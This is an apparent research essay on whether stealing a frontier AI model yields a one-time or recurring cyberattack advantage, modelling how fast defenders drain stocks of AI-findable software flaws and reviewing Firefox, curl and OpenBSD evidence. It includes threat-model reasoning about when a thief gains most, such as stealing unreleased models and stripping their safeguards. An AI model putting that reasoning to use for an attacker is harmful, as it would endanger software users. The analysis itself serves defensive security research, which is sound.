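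Undiscovered flaws can't be counted, and Chauvin presents the estimate as a best guess and asks other specialists for theirs. The first reason is also weak evidence about how many flaws remain, because the first thorough search of neglected code will turn up a lot of flaws whether it finds 80% of them or 20%. The second reason is better because it concerns the flaws themselves. If severe flaws really are shallow, a more capable model would find fewer additional ones.

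Evidence on spending fits this second reason. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, counted high and critical flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Spending may explain much of the rise, since Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. If the flaws survived mainly because too little searching was done, a well-funded search with current models could remove most of them, leaving much less for later models to find.

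### Why 2026 and 2027 could be rough

Chauvin expects AI discovery of software flaws to favour defenders in the long run but forecasts a difficult 2026 and 2027. Patches reach users slowly, and attackers can use each one to find the flaw it fixes. Some older devices cannot be updated. Some organisations delay updates because a faulty one can do damage, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

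Attackers have also left most of the available flaws unused. In 2025, software makers and researchers published about 4,000 flaws rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. Assuming that most critical flaws are exploitable, Chauvin thinks attackers left the rest unused mainly because they lacked the time to write exploits. Models that write exploits would remove this limit while many of the flaws were still unpatched.

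The rough period would end as patches spread and developers began to run the same models on new code before releasing it. Anthropic also describes a risky interim followed by much safer software, but gives no date for its end.

### A simple model of the stock

How long the window stays open depends on how quickly defenders drain the stock of findable flaws. Let U be the number of unrepaired flaws that a given model could find, and b the number of new ones that programmers add each month. Let r be the monthly rate at which defenders remove flaws, where removing one means finding it, fixing it and installing the fix. Then:

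dU/dt = b − rU

If the stock is U(0) when models cross the threshold, its size t months later is:

U(t) = U(0)e^(−rt) + (b/r)(1 − e^(−rt))

The first term is the number of old flaws that remain. The second is the number of newer flaws that defenders have not yet removed, and it levels off at b/r, where defenders remove flaws as fast as new ones arrive.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) uses a related equation for the number of undiscovered flaws in an organisation's systems. If no new flaws arrive, searching eventually finds them all. If new flaws keep arriving, faster discovery causes a temporary shock while the old ones are found. The one-time window is the period of this shock, after which a steady flow of new flaws continues indefinitely.

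The numbers in this table are illustrative. Each row starts with 10,000 flaws.

| Removal rate r | New flaws per month b | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 24 months | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 9,140 | 3,710 | 1,820 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 9,900 | 8,930 | 8,090 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 9,070 | 3,150 | 1,090 | 200 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 9,330 | 5,110 | 3,640 | 3,000 |

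In the first row, a thief who arrives after one month has five times as many flaws available as one who arrives after 24, but in the second row only 22% more. The window in the second row barely closes, so a theft late in those two years is almost as bad as an early one. Even after many years, that row's stock would not fall below 5,000, half its starting level. The one-time view therefore holds only if r is high enough that b/r is a small fraction of the starting stock.

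The last two rows change only the number of new flaws. This makes little difference in the first year, when most flaws are old, but a large difference later. With 20 new flaws a month, the stock eventually falls by 98%, and with 300 it falls by 70%.

The equation favors defenders in one respect. With a constant r of 0.10, they remove 1,000 flaws a month at the start, when they have had the least time to prepare, and about 180 a month after two years. Faghani instead caps the number of repairs per month. If defenders could remove at most 300 flaws a month and programmers added 100, the stock would fall from 10,000 to 7,600 after one year and 5,200 after two.

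The ceiling is also why the overload is worst at the beginning. In Faghani's model, the number of flaws a search finds is proportional to the number still hidden. If twice as many flaws are hidden, half the increase in search speed is enough to overwhelm the repair teams. Faghani simulated a network of 260 connected systems in which discovery ran at eight times its normal speed. Doubling repair capacity left an average of 0.33 unrepaired flaws per system. Restricting how attackers could spread between systems, without adding repair capacity, left an average of 0.88 per system.

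Some open-source projects may already be at such a ceiling, since their maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to write patches. If so, the window there would stay open longer than the first row of the table suggests.

### What a thief would get

After the theft, the thief needs time to find suitable computers and get the model working, and may then be able to run only a partial search. If the theft happens in month s, set-up takes d months and the search finds a share p of the open flaws, the thief gets about p × U(s + d) flaws.

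Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, if set-up takes three months and the search finds 30% of open flaws, a theft in month 1 yields about 2,110 flaws, one in month 12 about 900, and one in month 24 about 480. The partial search cuts every figure by the same proportion, so it does not change how much the date matters. The three-month delay slightly reduces the advantage of a theft in month 1 over one in month 24, from 5 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1. A set-up time of a year would reduce it to 2.8 to 1.

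This assumes the thief searches at random. If everyone finds the easy flaws first, a late thief with a small budget will mostly rediscover flaws that defenders have already fixed, and the date will matter more. It will matter less if the thief can tell which code defenders have neglected.

Defenders also remove flaws that a thief has already found. At r = 0.10, they remove half of any set in about seven months, so a thief who saves flaws for later loses much of the advantage of having stolen early.

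The number of flaws is an imperfect guide to the harm, because a thief who wants to get into one particular organisation may need only one flaw that works there. Suppose each flaw independently has a 1 in 500 chance of working against a given target. Then 2,110 flaws give a 99% chance that at least one works, and 480 still give 62%. If the target is better defended and the chance is 1 in 5,000, the figures are 34% and 9%. On these made-up numbers, reducing the stock from 2,110 flaws to 480 cuts the thief's chance of getting in by about three-quarters for the better-defended target, but by only a little over a third for the weaker one.

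### Why an earlier theft yields little

U counts the flaws that a particular model can find, so it is smaller for a weaker model. If an earlier model could find only 5% of the 10,000 flaws in the example, a thief who stole it could find at most 500. Before the threshold, repair also keeps up with discovery, so defenders with the same model would fix those flaws about as fast as they found them. The stolen copy does not improve when the developer trains a better model, and the flaws it can find are probably among the first that defenders will find with the better one.

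An earlier thief would also have had trouble using the flaws, since Opus 4.6 could rarely exploit the ones it found in Firefox.

The spending evidence complicates this. If earlier models could have found many of the same flaws, a rich thief could have used one to search heavily before April 2026, when defenders had barely started. Epoch AI also reports a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but the claim suggests that the ability to find flaws arrived gradually. The jump was clearer in exploit writing, where Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. So the argument that a thief would have gained little before April 2026 depends mainly on the earlier models' weakness at writing exploits.

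### When attackers multiply

The stock model counts every open flaw equally, but a flaw that stays open for a year may attract many more attackers than one that closes in a week. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this with a queue. New flaws appear at rate γ. Defenders discover each one after a random delay, at rate δ, then patch known flaws one at a time, in order of discovery, at rate μ. Because new flaws keep joining the queue, the effective patching rate is μ − γ.

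Attackers meanwhile gather around each flaw. Some arrive on their own, and each active attacker also draws in others at rate λ. An attacker uses the flaw and then leaves, at rate θ. The number of attackers on an unpatched flaw therefore grows at rate κ = λ − θ. The measure of risk is how many times attackers can be expected to use a flaw before defenders patch it, and it stays finite only under this condition:

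κ < δ and κ < μ − γ

The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and also more slowly than they clear the queue. After a long time t, the number of attackers has grown in proportion to e^(κt), while the chance that the flaw is still open has shrunk in proportion to e^(−mt), where m is the slower of the two defensive rates. If κ is larger than m, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attacks that the average has no upper limit, even though most flaws are attacked only a few times.

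In the paper's numerical example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and the effective patching rate is 0.20. The condition holds, and attackers use each flaw 34 times on average. Cosandal and colleagues then suppose that AI doubles the abilities of both sides. Discovery rises to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20, but attacker growth rises to 0.55. Because attacker growth now exceeds the discovery rate, the expected number of uses per flaw becomes infinite.

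This result depends on keeping θ, the rate at which attackers use the flaw and leave, at 0.25 while doubling λ, the rate at which they draw in others, from 0.40 to 0.80. That is why growth more than triples. If AI doubled θ too, growth would be 0.30, the condition would hold, and the same formula would give about 7 uses per flaw instead of 34. Equal improvement on both sides can therefore make things worse, but a small change in the assumptions makes them better.

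The paper's advice on resources is more robust. If defenders can divide a fixed amount of effort between discovery and patching, they do best when δ = μ − γ, because the slower step sets the limit. The stock model doesn't show this because it uses a single r. If patching is the slower step, as it may already be in many open-source projects, defenders could search ten times as fast and barely change r.

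The queueing model fits the years after the window better than the window itself. It starts with no stock of old flaws, and it assumes that defenders can patch flaws faster than new ones appear, since otherwise the queue grows forever. It also fits a publicly known flaw better than one that a thief keeps secret, because a secret flaw does not draw in other attackers. In a second version, where attackers lose interest over time, the average stays finite. But the condition still matters for the one-time view, because even a few remaining flaws can do a lot of damage if some stay open long enough for many attackers to find them.

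### What has to be true

The window closes for good only if the stock of flaws runs down as defenders search. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that it will. In its model, the rate of discovery falls with time as t^(−α), where a smaller α means a more creative searcher. Simple fuzzers had an α between 2 and 4, and their discoveries stopped within a few months. People hunting for rewards had an α of about 0.4, which means they find about half as many flaws in the second year as in the first and are still finding some after ten years. In the stock model with r = 0.10, defenders remove only 30% as many of the old flaws in the second year as in the first. If AI models search more like people than like fuzzers, r will fall over time and the window will close more slowly.

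For the window to occur only once, new flaws also have to arrive slowly. Checking code before release should help, but AI makes it easy to write much more code. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a prediction that AI will yield "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Mozilla warns that programs written with AI could grow beyond what people can understand, and flaws might then become harder to find as fast as models got better at finding them.

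The window is a one-time event only if the thief and the defenders find mostly the same flaws. Chauvin thinks they probably would if they used the same model on the same code. If their searches were independent and each found 70–80% of the flaws, 16–21% of all the flaws would be known to the thief but missed by the defenders, however quickly the defenders repaired the ones they found.

Defenders also have to install fixes on the affected machines. An r of 0.10 means the average flaw lasts ten months before defenders have found it, fixed it and installed the fix. Based on earlier data, Lohn and Jackson assumed that half of the affected systems have a patch after about 100 days, which makes the average wait almost five months. Installation alone would then take nearly half of the ten months.

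Defenders also need enough time with the capability before attackers get it. With r = 0.10 and 100 new flaws a month, the stock of flaws would still be at 59% of its starting size after six months and 37% after twelve. Those two periods are the ends of Amodei's range for Chinese models. If attackers could get an equally good model by then without stealing one, a later theft would matter less, but only because they no longer needed to steal it.

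Finally, the thief has to be able to turn flaws into attacks before defenders fix them. A thief who finds 2,000 flaws but can't exploit them, or who waits until most are fixed, gains little from having stolen the model early.

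## Two opposing views, that the window keeps reopening and that theft adds little

Two other views oppose the idea of a one-time window. The first is that defenders never run out of flaws to fix, because each stronger model exposes more of them and programmers keep adding new ones, so the latest model is always worth stealing. The second is that a theft changes little whenever it happens, because attackers can get the same ability elsewhere and are limited mostly by something other than the supply of flaws. Few of the people who make these arguments were writing about stolen models, but the arguments still apply.

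### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

The dispute over whether flaws can run out is older than AI models. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, Schneier (2014) thought the US government's choice between repairing the flaws it finds and keeping them for attacks depended on how many exist. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes one an attacker might have used. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, and repairing the ones Americans find barely slows attackers.

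Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

Geer (2015) argued in *The Undiscovered* that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value. He had recommended that the US government buy up the world's supply of flaws and fix them all, which makes sense only if flaws are fairly scarce.

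Geer also suggested a way to find out, borrowed from biologists who count frogs in a pond. If one search finds n₁ flaws, an independent search finds n₂, and m of them turn up in both, the total is about:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

A small overlap means that many flaws remain unseen. Geer proposed having three or more teams test the same software separately.

In 2026 the security company Echo did something similar with AI models. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, searched three widely used open-source projects. After Echo removed repeats and false reports, 121 issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

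On average, each model found about 48 issues and shared about eight with each of the others. Geer's formula gives a total of roughly 300 issues, so the three models together had found about 40% of them. This total is a crude estimate, too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others and too high if each model specialises in different kinds. Still, 40% is well below the 70–80% of severe flaws that Chauvin thinks Mythos Preview and earlier tools found. Echo spent only $22 to $303 on each model, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

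Geer's other method estimates the total number of flaws from two equal searches in a row. If the first removes n₁ flaws and the second n₂, the original number was about n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, use this method to argue that flaws were always dense and only seemed rare because the tools were weak. In their example, human testers find 80 flaws and then 60, which implies 320 in total. An AI system finds 800 and then 720, which implies 8,000.

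They made up these numbers for their example, and their employer, HackerOne, sells bug-finding services. The example also supports the one-time view better than they suggest. Finding 800 of 8,000 flaws removes a tenth of them, and twenty hunts that each removed a tenth of the remaining flaws would leave about 12%, so even a large stock can run out if hunts are cheap.

The reopening view would have better evidence if each new search found at least as many flaws as the last. A ProPublica story on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page describes something like this at Microsoft. In April 2026, Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, and it found even more in the first half of May. But Microsoft's engineers had only just received the model, so they may have found more because they searched harder in May.

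Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computing that undiscovered flaws are "essentially unlimited in practice". The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. So nobody can build a tool that lists every flaw in every program. Spring concludes that money is better spent on fast patching and on systems that survive an attack than on trying to find every flaw.

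Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and AI has made them much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. But a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state, and Spring's better argument is that a vulnerability is a breach of a security policy, which may be unwritten, differs between organisations and changes over time. The same program can therefore be safe in one place and vulnerable in another. "Essentially unlimited" looks too strong for a single well-defined library, but is more plausible for large systems that people keep connecting in new ways.

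### Why a stronger model might find a new batch

The flaws that one model can find may run out while the next model finds others. Logic flaws, in which a program breaks an unstated rule such as who may carry out an operation, may be an example. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these flaws rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic's models have now found new ones in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux kernel's eBPF component and Caliptra, a security component for chips, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026).

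More direct evidence appeared in October, when Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that an unreleased research model had found critical flaws in some of the world's most widely used software over a few months. The model wrote working attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux, and the Linux attack took control of a machine without any action by its user. Mythos Preview had already searched the major browsers and operating systems that spring. The research model came later and still found critical flaws in them, as we would expect if the window keeps reopening. But five examples can't show whether the total number of flaws is falling, and an older model might have found the same flaws with a longer search.

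Scores on CyberGym, an academic test of flaw finding, are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models went from finding under 20% of the test's flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. That is fast progress, but it leaves less than 15% for later models to find. However, such a test can contain only flaws that somebody already knew about.

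The fullest case that discovery has a long way to go is Vlcek's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, published by AISLE, a company that sells flaw-finding tools. Vlcek agrees with Mozilla that flaws are finite but thinks searchers are "nowhere near the saturation point". When everyone uses the same public models, flaws that are easy for those models to find lose their value to attackers, because defenders fix them within days. Each advance also makes some previously undiscoverable flaws findable and exposes harder ones behind them. Vlcek notes that fuzzing never "finished" OpenSSL, and that automated testing still turns up flaws in programs after ten years of testing them.

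A comparison at Google fits this. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two tools that search V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In six months, the AI-based BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with a 25% overlap. In separate experiments, the overlap was closer to 60%. In both cases, each method missed many flaws that the other could find, in code that Google had fuzzed for years.

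Vlcek also cites the price of exploits. The most that brokers would pay rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now $7–9 million. Vlcek argues that the price should have fallen if AI had made valuable flaws easy to find. But prices would also rise if usable flaws in well-defended phones were running out, as the one-time view expects. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites people in the trade who explain the increase by the extra time and complexity that exploits need as manufacturers harden their products. Prices therefore show that working exploits are scarce, but are weak evidence of how many flaws are left.

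### What stays scarce for defenders

Pesoli and colleagues, who all have ties to security companies, use "bugonomics" for the study of what each step between a suspected flaw and a released fix costs. They write the total cost of a search as:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

The terms are the costs of generating candidates (C_G), checking them (C_V), showing how much harm they could do (C_I), preparing a fix (C_R), and reviewing and releasing it (C_T). In this account, AI has made candidates easy to generate, so the time of the people who check and release fixes becomes the scarce resource.

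They illustrate this with the 112 Firefox reports from Opus 4.6, of which Mozilla counted 22 as vulnerabilities. If an expert costs $100–250 an hour and takes half an hour to two hours per report, checking all 112 costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. By comparison, Anthropic's OpenBSD search with Mythos Preview cost at most about $400–800 per finding.

A thief doesn't have to prepare or release fixes. If that work remains difficult while finding flaws gets easier, each new model brings more flaws within reach faster than defenders can remove them. Models may make repair easier too, but Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, is less confident about this than about discovery, because a good patch often requires a wider understanding of the system and more testing.

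New code would replenish the stock of flaws even if models stopped improving. Schneier says that programs AI writes on demand are generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people requesting them don't understand security. Six months later, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* that progress was slow. Better models could reverse this, and Schneier counts how well they will write secure code among the main unknowns. Programs made for a single company are also harder to attack, because outsiders usually can't get a copy to examine.

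Some devices never get a fix. This supports the reopening view less than it may seem to, because once a flaw in such a device is public, an attacker can use it without stealing a new model.

Schneier's position has changed since 2014. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he agreed with Mozilla that defenders could win decisively if they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

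### A series of windows

The stock model can include new models as well as new code. Suppose that each release brings K old flaws within reach that earlier models missed. The number of findable flaws then jumps by K at each release and falls between releases as defenders remove them. With a release every T months, the stock just after a release eventually settles at:

b/r + K / (1 − e^(−rT))

The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before: 10,000 flaws at the start, 100 new ones a month and a removal rate of 0.10. A new model arrives every six months, and each figure is the stock just after its release.

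| Month | No new batches | 3,000 flaws per release | 2,000 flaws, then half as many each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5,940 | 8,940 | 7,940 |
| 12 | 3,710 | 8,360 | 5,810 |
| 18 | 2,490 | 8,040 | 4,140 |
| 24 | 1,820 | 7,860 | 2,970 |

When each release adds 3,000 flaws, the stock never gets close to empty and eventually swings between about 7,650 just after a release and 4,650 just before the next. A stolen model still loses value as it ages. In month 24, a thief with the original model can find only 1,820 flaws, while one who has just stolen the latest model can find 7,860. Under these assumptions, the age of the stolen model matters far more than how long ago the threshold was crossed.

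If each batch is half the size of the previous one, the later windows shrink quickly and the result looks much more like a one-time event. The halving column is close to the upper end of Chauvin's estimate, which implies that all later models together could add only about 2,500 to 4,300 old flaws to a starting stock of 10,000. Both views allow for later models finding some flaws, so they differ on how large the later batches will be.

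Until defenders begin to search with the new model, they also repair flaws in a new batch only by chance. A thief who copies the weights before then can search for almost the whole batch.

### Why a theft might change little

People who think theft adds little question what a thief would gain. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* finds several possible reasons for stealing a leading model weak. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to the model, because OpenAI has more chips and lower costs. The weights reveal the model's design but few of the methods that produced it. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but probably not if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

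Banerjee does list misuse as a reason, since a thief can remove the safeguards. The point about open-weight models weakens this reason too, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Banerjee describes the post as hastily written, and it doesn't discuss software flaws in any detail, so it is better read as a list of considerations than as a full argument.

Echo's test gives the argument some support. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, found real issues that Mythos 5.1 missed, and its search cost $22 against $303 for Mythos. But it was the worst of the three at judging which flaws an attacker could exploit, so it isn't a full substitute. Rival companies' closed models are even weaker substitutes. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI had a model that it rated Critical, but an attacker would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring to use it.

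The states most able to steal a model may need it least, because they may already hold many unreported flaws. Stuxnet, a US and Israeli cyberweapon, used four zero-days, and Schneier inferred in 2014 that a government willing to use four on one operation probably held 100 or more. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the United States has had a formal policy since 2010 for deciding which flaws to keep and which to report. Pesoli and colleagues add that a flaw that survived for twenty years may have been unknown only to the public, since government contractors and private brokers have long searched the same code.

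A hundred zero-days may be enough for espionage against chosen targets, but that is a small number for an attacker who wants to hit thousands of different systems at once. Criminals and smaller states have far fewer. So the argument that theft adds little is strong for the leading cyber powers and much weaker for anyone who might buy or receive a copy of the model from them.

The last argument is that a lack of new flaws was never the main thing holding attackers back. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers take the easiest reliable route, which is often a stolen password, a deceived employee or a flaw that is already public. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 20% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 22%. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, put exploitation at 33%. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many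 software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck, attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. VulnCheck called AI discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

These figures describe attackers for whom new exploits were expensive. If a stolen model makes exploits cheap, the cheapest reliable route may change. Pesoli and colleagues wrote before GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's October results. Opus 4.6 wrote the Firefox exploits they priced at about $2,000 each, which were crude and worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. The later advances weaken their claim that exploits are scarce more than their claim that a real attack needs more than an exploit.

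### The exception for unreleased models

Banerjee makes one large exception. A thief who takes a model before its release might gain a lot, but only if the model greatly speeds up AI research. Banerjee's example is a future OpenAI model that makes research five times as fast, which would help a lagging country overtake the leaders.

Software flaws are a reason to widen this exception. A thief can gain from an unreleased model, whether or not an open-weight model or rival product matches it, because few defenders have searched with it. For months, this was true of the research model behind Anthropic's October attacks, apart from whatever searching and reporting Anthropic itself did. A thief who copied such a model could have searched for the same flaws in Chrome and Windows before fixes existed.

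Banerjee also thinks that thieves might get only one chance to steal a model, because AI companies would tighten security after a theft, but would not be surprised if they got several. A thief with one chance would have to choose which model to take and when. On the reopening view, the best choice is to steal the newest model as soon as it exists. On the one-time view, a thief who waits for a better model loses the flaws that defenders repair in the meantime.

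### Five questions that divide the views

The three views differ on five questions of fact. The answers may also vary by type of software, with browsers perhaps following the one-time pattern while office software or factory equipment does not.

| Question | The window opens once | It reopens with each model | Theft adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stock of flaws run down? | Yes. Later models find far fewer new flaws in code that earlier ones searched. | No. Each model brings a large new batch, and new code adds more. | It hardly matters, because attackers have enough flaws either way. |
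| Do a thief and the defenders find the same flaws? | Mostly, so repairs also remove the thief's flaws. | Mostly if they use the same model, but a newer one finds flaws that defenders with an older one missed. | The thief mostly finds flaws that other attackers could find without the stolen model. |
| How long do fixes take to reach the machines that need them? | Months, for most machines that matter. | Too long to finish before the next model arrives. Some machines never get them. | So long that publicly known flaws are enough for most attacks. |
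| How long do defenders keep their head start? | Long enough to repair most of the stock, unless a theft ends it early. | A short time with each new model, so every release starts another race. | A few months at most, so a theft gives attackers the ability only slightly sooner. |
| Could a thief turn flaws into attacks, and when would it strike? | Yes, and soon after the theft, before repairs catch up. | Yes, after each theft of a newer model. | Rarely on a larger scale than before, because skilled staff and access to targets limit attacks more than flaws do. |

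## Whether the stock of flaws runs down

If the stock of flaws is running down, people who search the same code repeatedly should find fewer each time. This is hard to test because no two searches are quite alike. Roughly, the number of flaws that searchers find in a month is:

F = q × E × U

Here U is again the stock of findable flaws, E is the amount of searching, and q is the share of the stock that one unit of searching finds. A better model raises q, and can also raise U by bringing harder flaws within reach. A fall in F, the number of flaws found, therefore suggests a smaller stock only if neither the tools nor the effort declined. A rise in F is harder to interpret, because F can rise while the stock shrinks if someone pays for more searching. The published figure can also change because a software maker starts counting differently.

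### Earlier attempts to measure a decline

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether years of hunting for flaws had made software measurably safer. Publishing a flaw along with its fix leads to some break-ins on machines that still lack the fix. Keeping quiet is worse only if an attacker finds the same flaw independently and uses it in secret first. So publishing reduces the expected harm only if:

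p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p_r is the chance that an attacker also finds the flaw, C_priv is the harm from secret use, and C_pub is the harm after publication. If the stock of flaws is enormous, p_r is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good.

Rescorla dated 1,391 flaws from a US government catalogue to see whether the stock was shrinking. In four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the rate of discovery showed no reliable decline as the release aged. Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group clearly declined. The most favourable reading of the data gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years, and Rescorla could not rule out that there was no depletion. That half-life corresponds to a removal rate r of about 0.023 a month in the stock model, close to the rate of 0.02 at which the window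 barely closed.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first and every change to its code is public. Their baseline was version 2.3, released in May 1998. They collected 140 flaws reported over the next seven and a half years and read old versions by hand to work out when each flaw had entered the code.

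Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the baseline version. This is about as expected, since 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the baseline. It took at least 2.6 years for half of these old flaws to be found. But reports of them fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. Based on a model fitted to the data, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the old flaws by the end of the study, which implies that about 42 were left. At least one flaw of that age lasted much longer, until Mythos Preview found it in 2026 in OpenBSD code from 1998.

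Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. This is a serious gap, because *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of Mozilla's security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing them. A decline in reports could therefore mean that people had lost interest.

A longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and still concluded that the number of remaining flaws was falling in both. Six years later, AI models found hundreds more in Firefox, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. AI also found old flaws in OpenSSL, which had received a great deal of attention after Heartbleed. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, AISLE's AI tool found all 12 of the flaws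 that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, some of them decades old.

So the earlier declines were probably real, but only for flaws that people and fuzzers could find. The stock can run down for one kind of searcher and still be large for the next. The one-time view is correct only if the arrival of language models exposed a new stock of flaws and each new model does not expose another.

### Firefox

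Firefox has the best series of fix counts because the same team has searched the same product with successive models and has published how it counts. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) shows 20 to 30 fixes a month through 2025. The figures for February and March 2026 come from Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April*. Those for the two autumn releases come from Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026) and the Japanese news site 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026).

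| Period or release | Security flaws fixed |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Firefox 159 (27 October) | 167 |
| Firefox 160 (10 November) | 99 |

The steepest rise is from the 22 flaws that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6, fixed in Firefox 148, to the 271 found with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. The change of model explains only part of this rise. The 22 came from a two-week search. Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system and, still using Opus 4.6, found many more previously unknown flaws. By April the team had a complete process for running many searches in parallel, removing duplicates and passing the results to engineers, so it could switch to Mythos Preview as soon as it had access.

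Of the other 152 flaws fixed in April, outsiders reported 41. The remaining 111 split roughly evenly between Mythos Preview, other models in the same harness, and older techniques such as fuzzing. That brings the total to about 308 flaws for Mythos Preview and 37 for the other models, but the gap also depends on how much Mozilla used each one, and Mozilla had already run the other models on the code.

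Counting bugs is harder after April. Mozilla used to put many internally found bugs under a single entry in the public catalogue, and three such entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It was still grouping them in its summer advisory for Firefox 154 (Mozilla, 2026). It has since begun to publish a separate advisory for each internally found memory-safety bug, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. They warn that catalogue counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. A count of catalogue entries across the year would show a jump caused by the change in policy.

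The table avoids most of this problem, because its rows up to April count individual bugs and autumn entries usually cover one bug each. Mozilla also sped up its releases in September to one every two weeks, so Firefox 159 and 160 together cover about four weeks. They contain 266 fixes, not counting any in minor updates between them. That is about a third below April's rate and around ten times the rate of 2025.

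A fall of a third fits a shrinking stock, especially since models improved over those months, but it could also reflect less searching. April's effort was exceptional, with more than 100 people contributing code. If Mozilla searched only half as hard in the autumn, with tools that were no better, the same figures would fit a stock that had not shrunk.

The severity of the flaws shows little sign of depletion either. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Mythos Preview flaws (66%) as high severity, and 108 of the 167 in Firefox 159 (65%), according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). If searchers had already found most of the serious flaws, we might expect a larger share of minor ones by October.

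In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported the closest thing to a second search with a newer model. The specialised OpenAI model found 81 flaws, 30% as many as Mythos Preview's 271, after Mozilla had spent more than half a year searching with AI. This seems to fit the one-time view, in which batches shrink, better than the view that every model finds an equal batch. But OpenAI may have searched less than Mozilla did, and some of the 81 may be in code written since April. Mozilla also said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's old flaws.

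### curl

curl is a much smaller program than Firefox, and several AI tools have searched it. Daniel Stenberg closed its reward programme for bug reports in January 2026 because people were using AI to send in convincing but false ones. By the spring, Resilient Cyber reports, he was crediting AI-assisted tools with helping to fix more than 100 bugs. The researcher Joshua Rogers had started this by checking the tools' results before sending them on. These bugs had survived years of fuzzing and several human audits.

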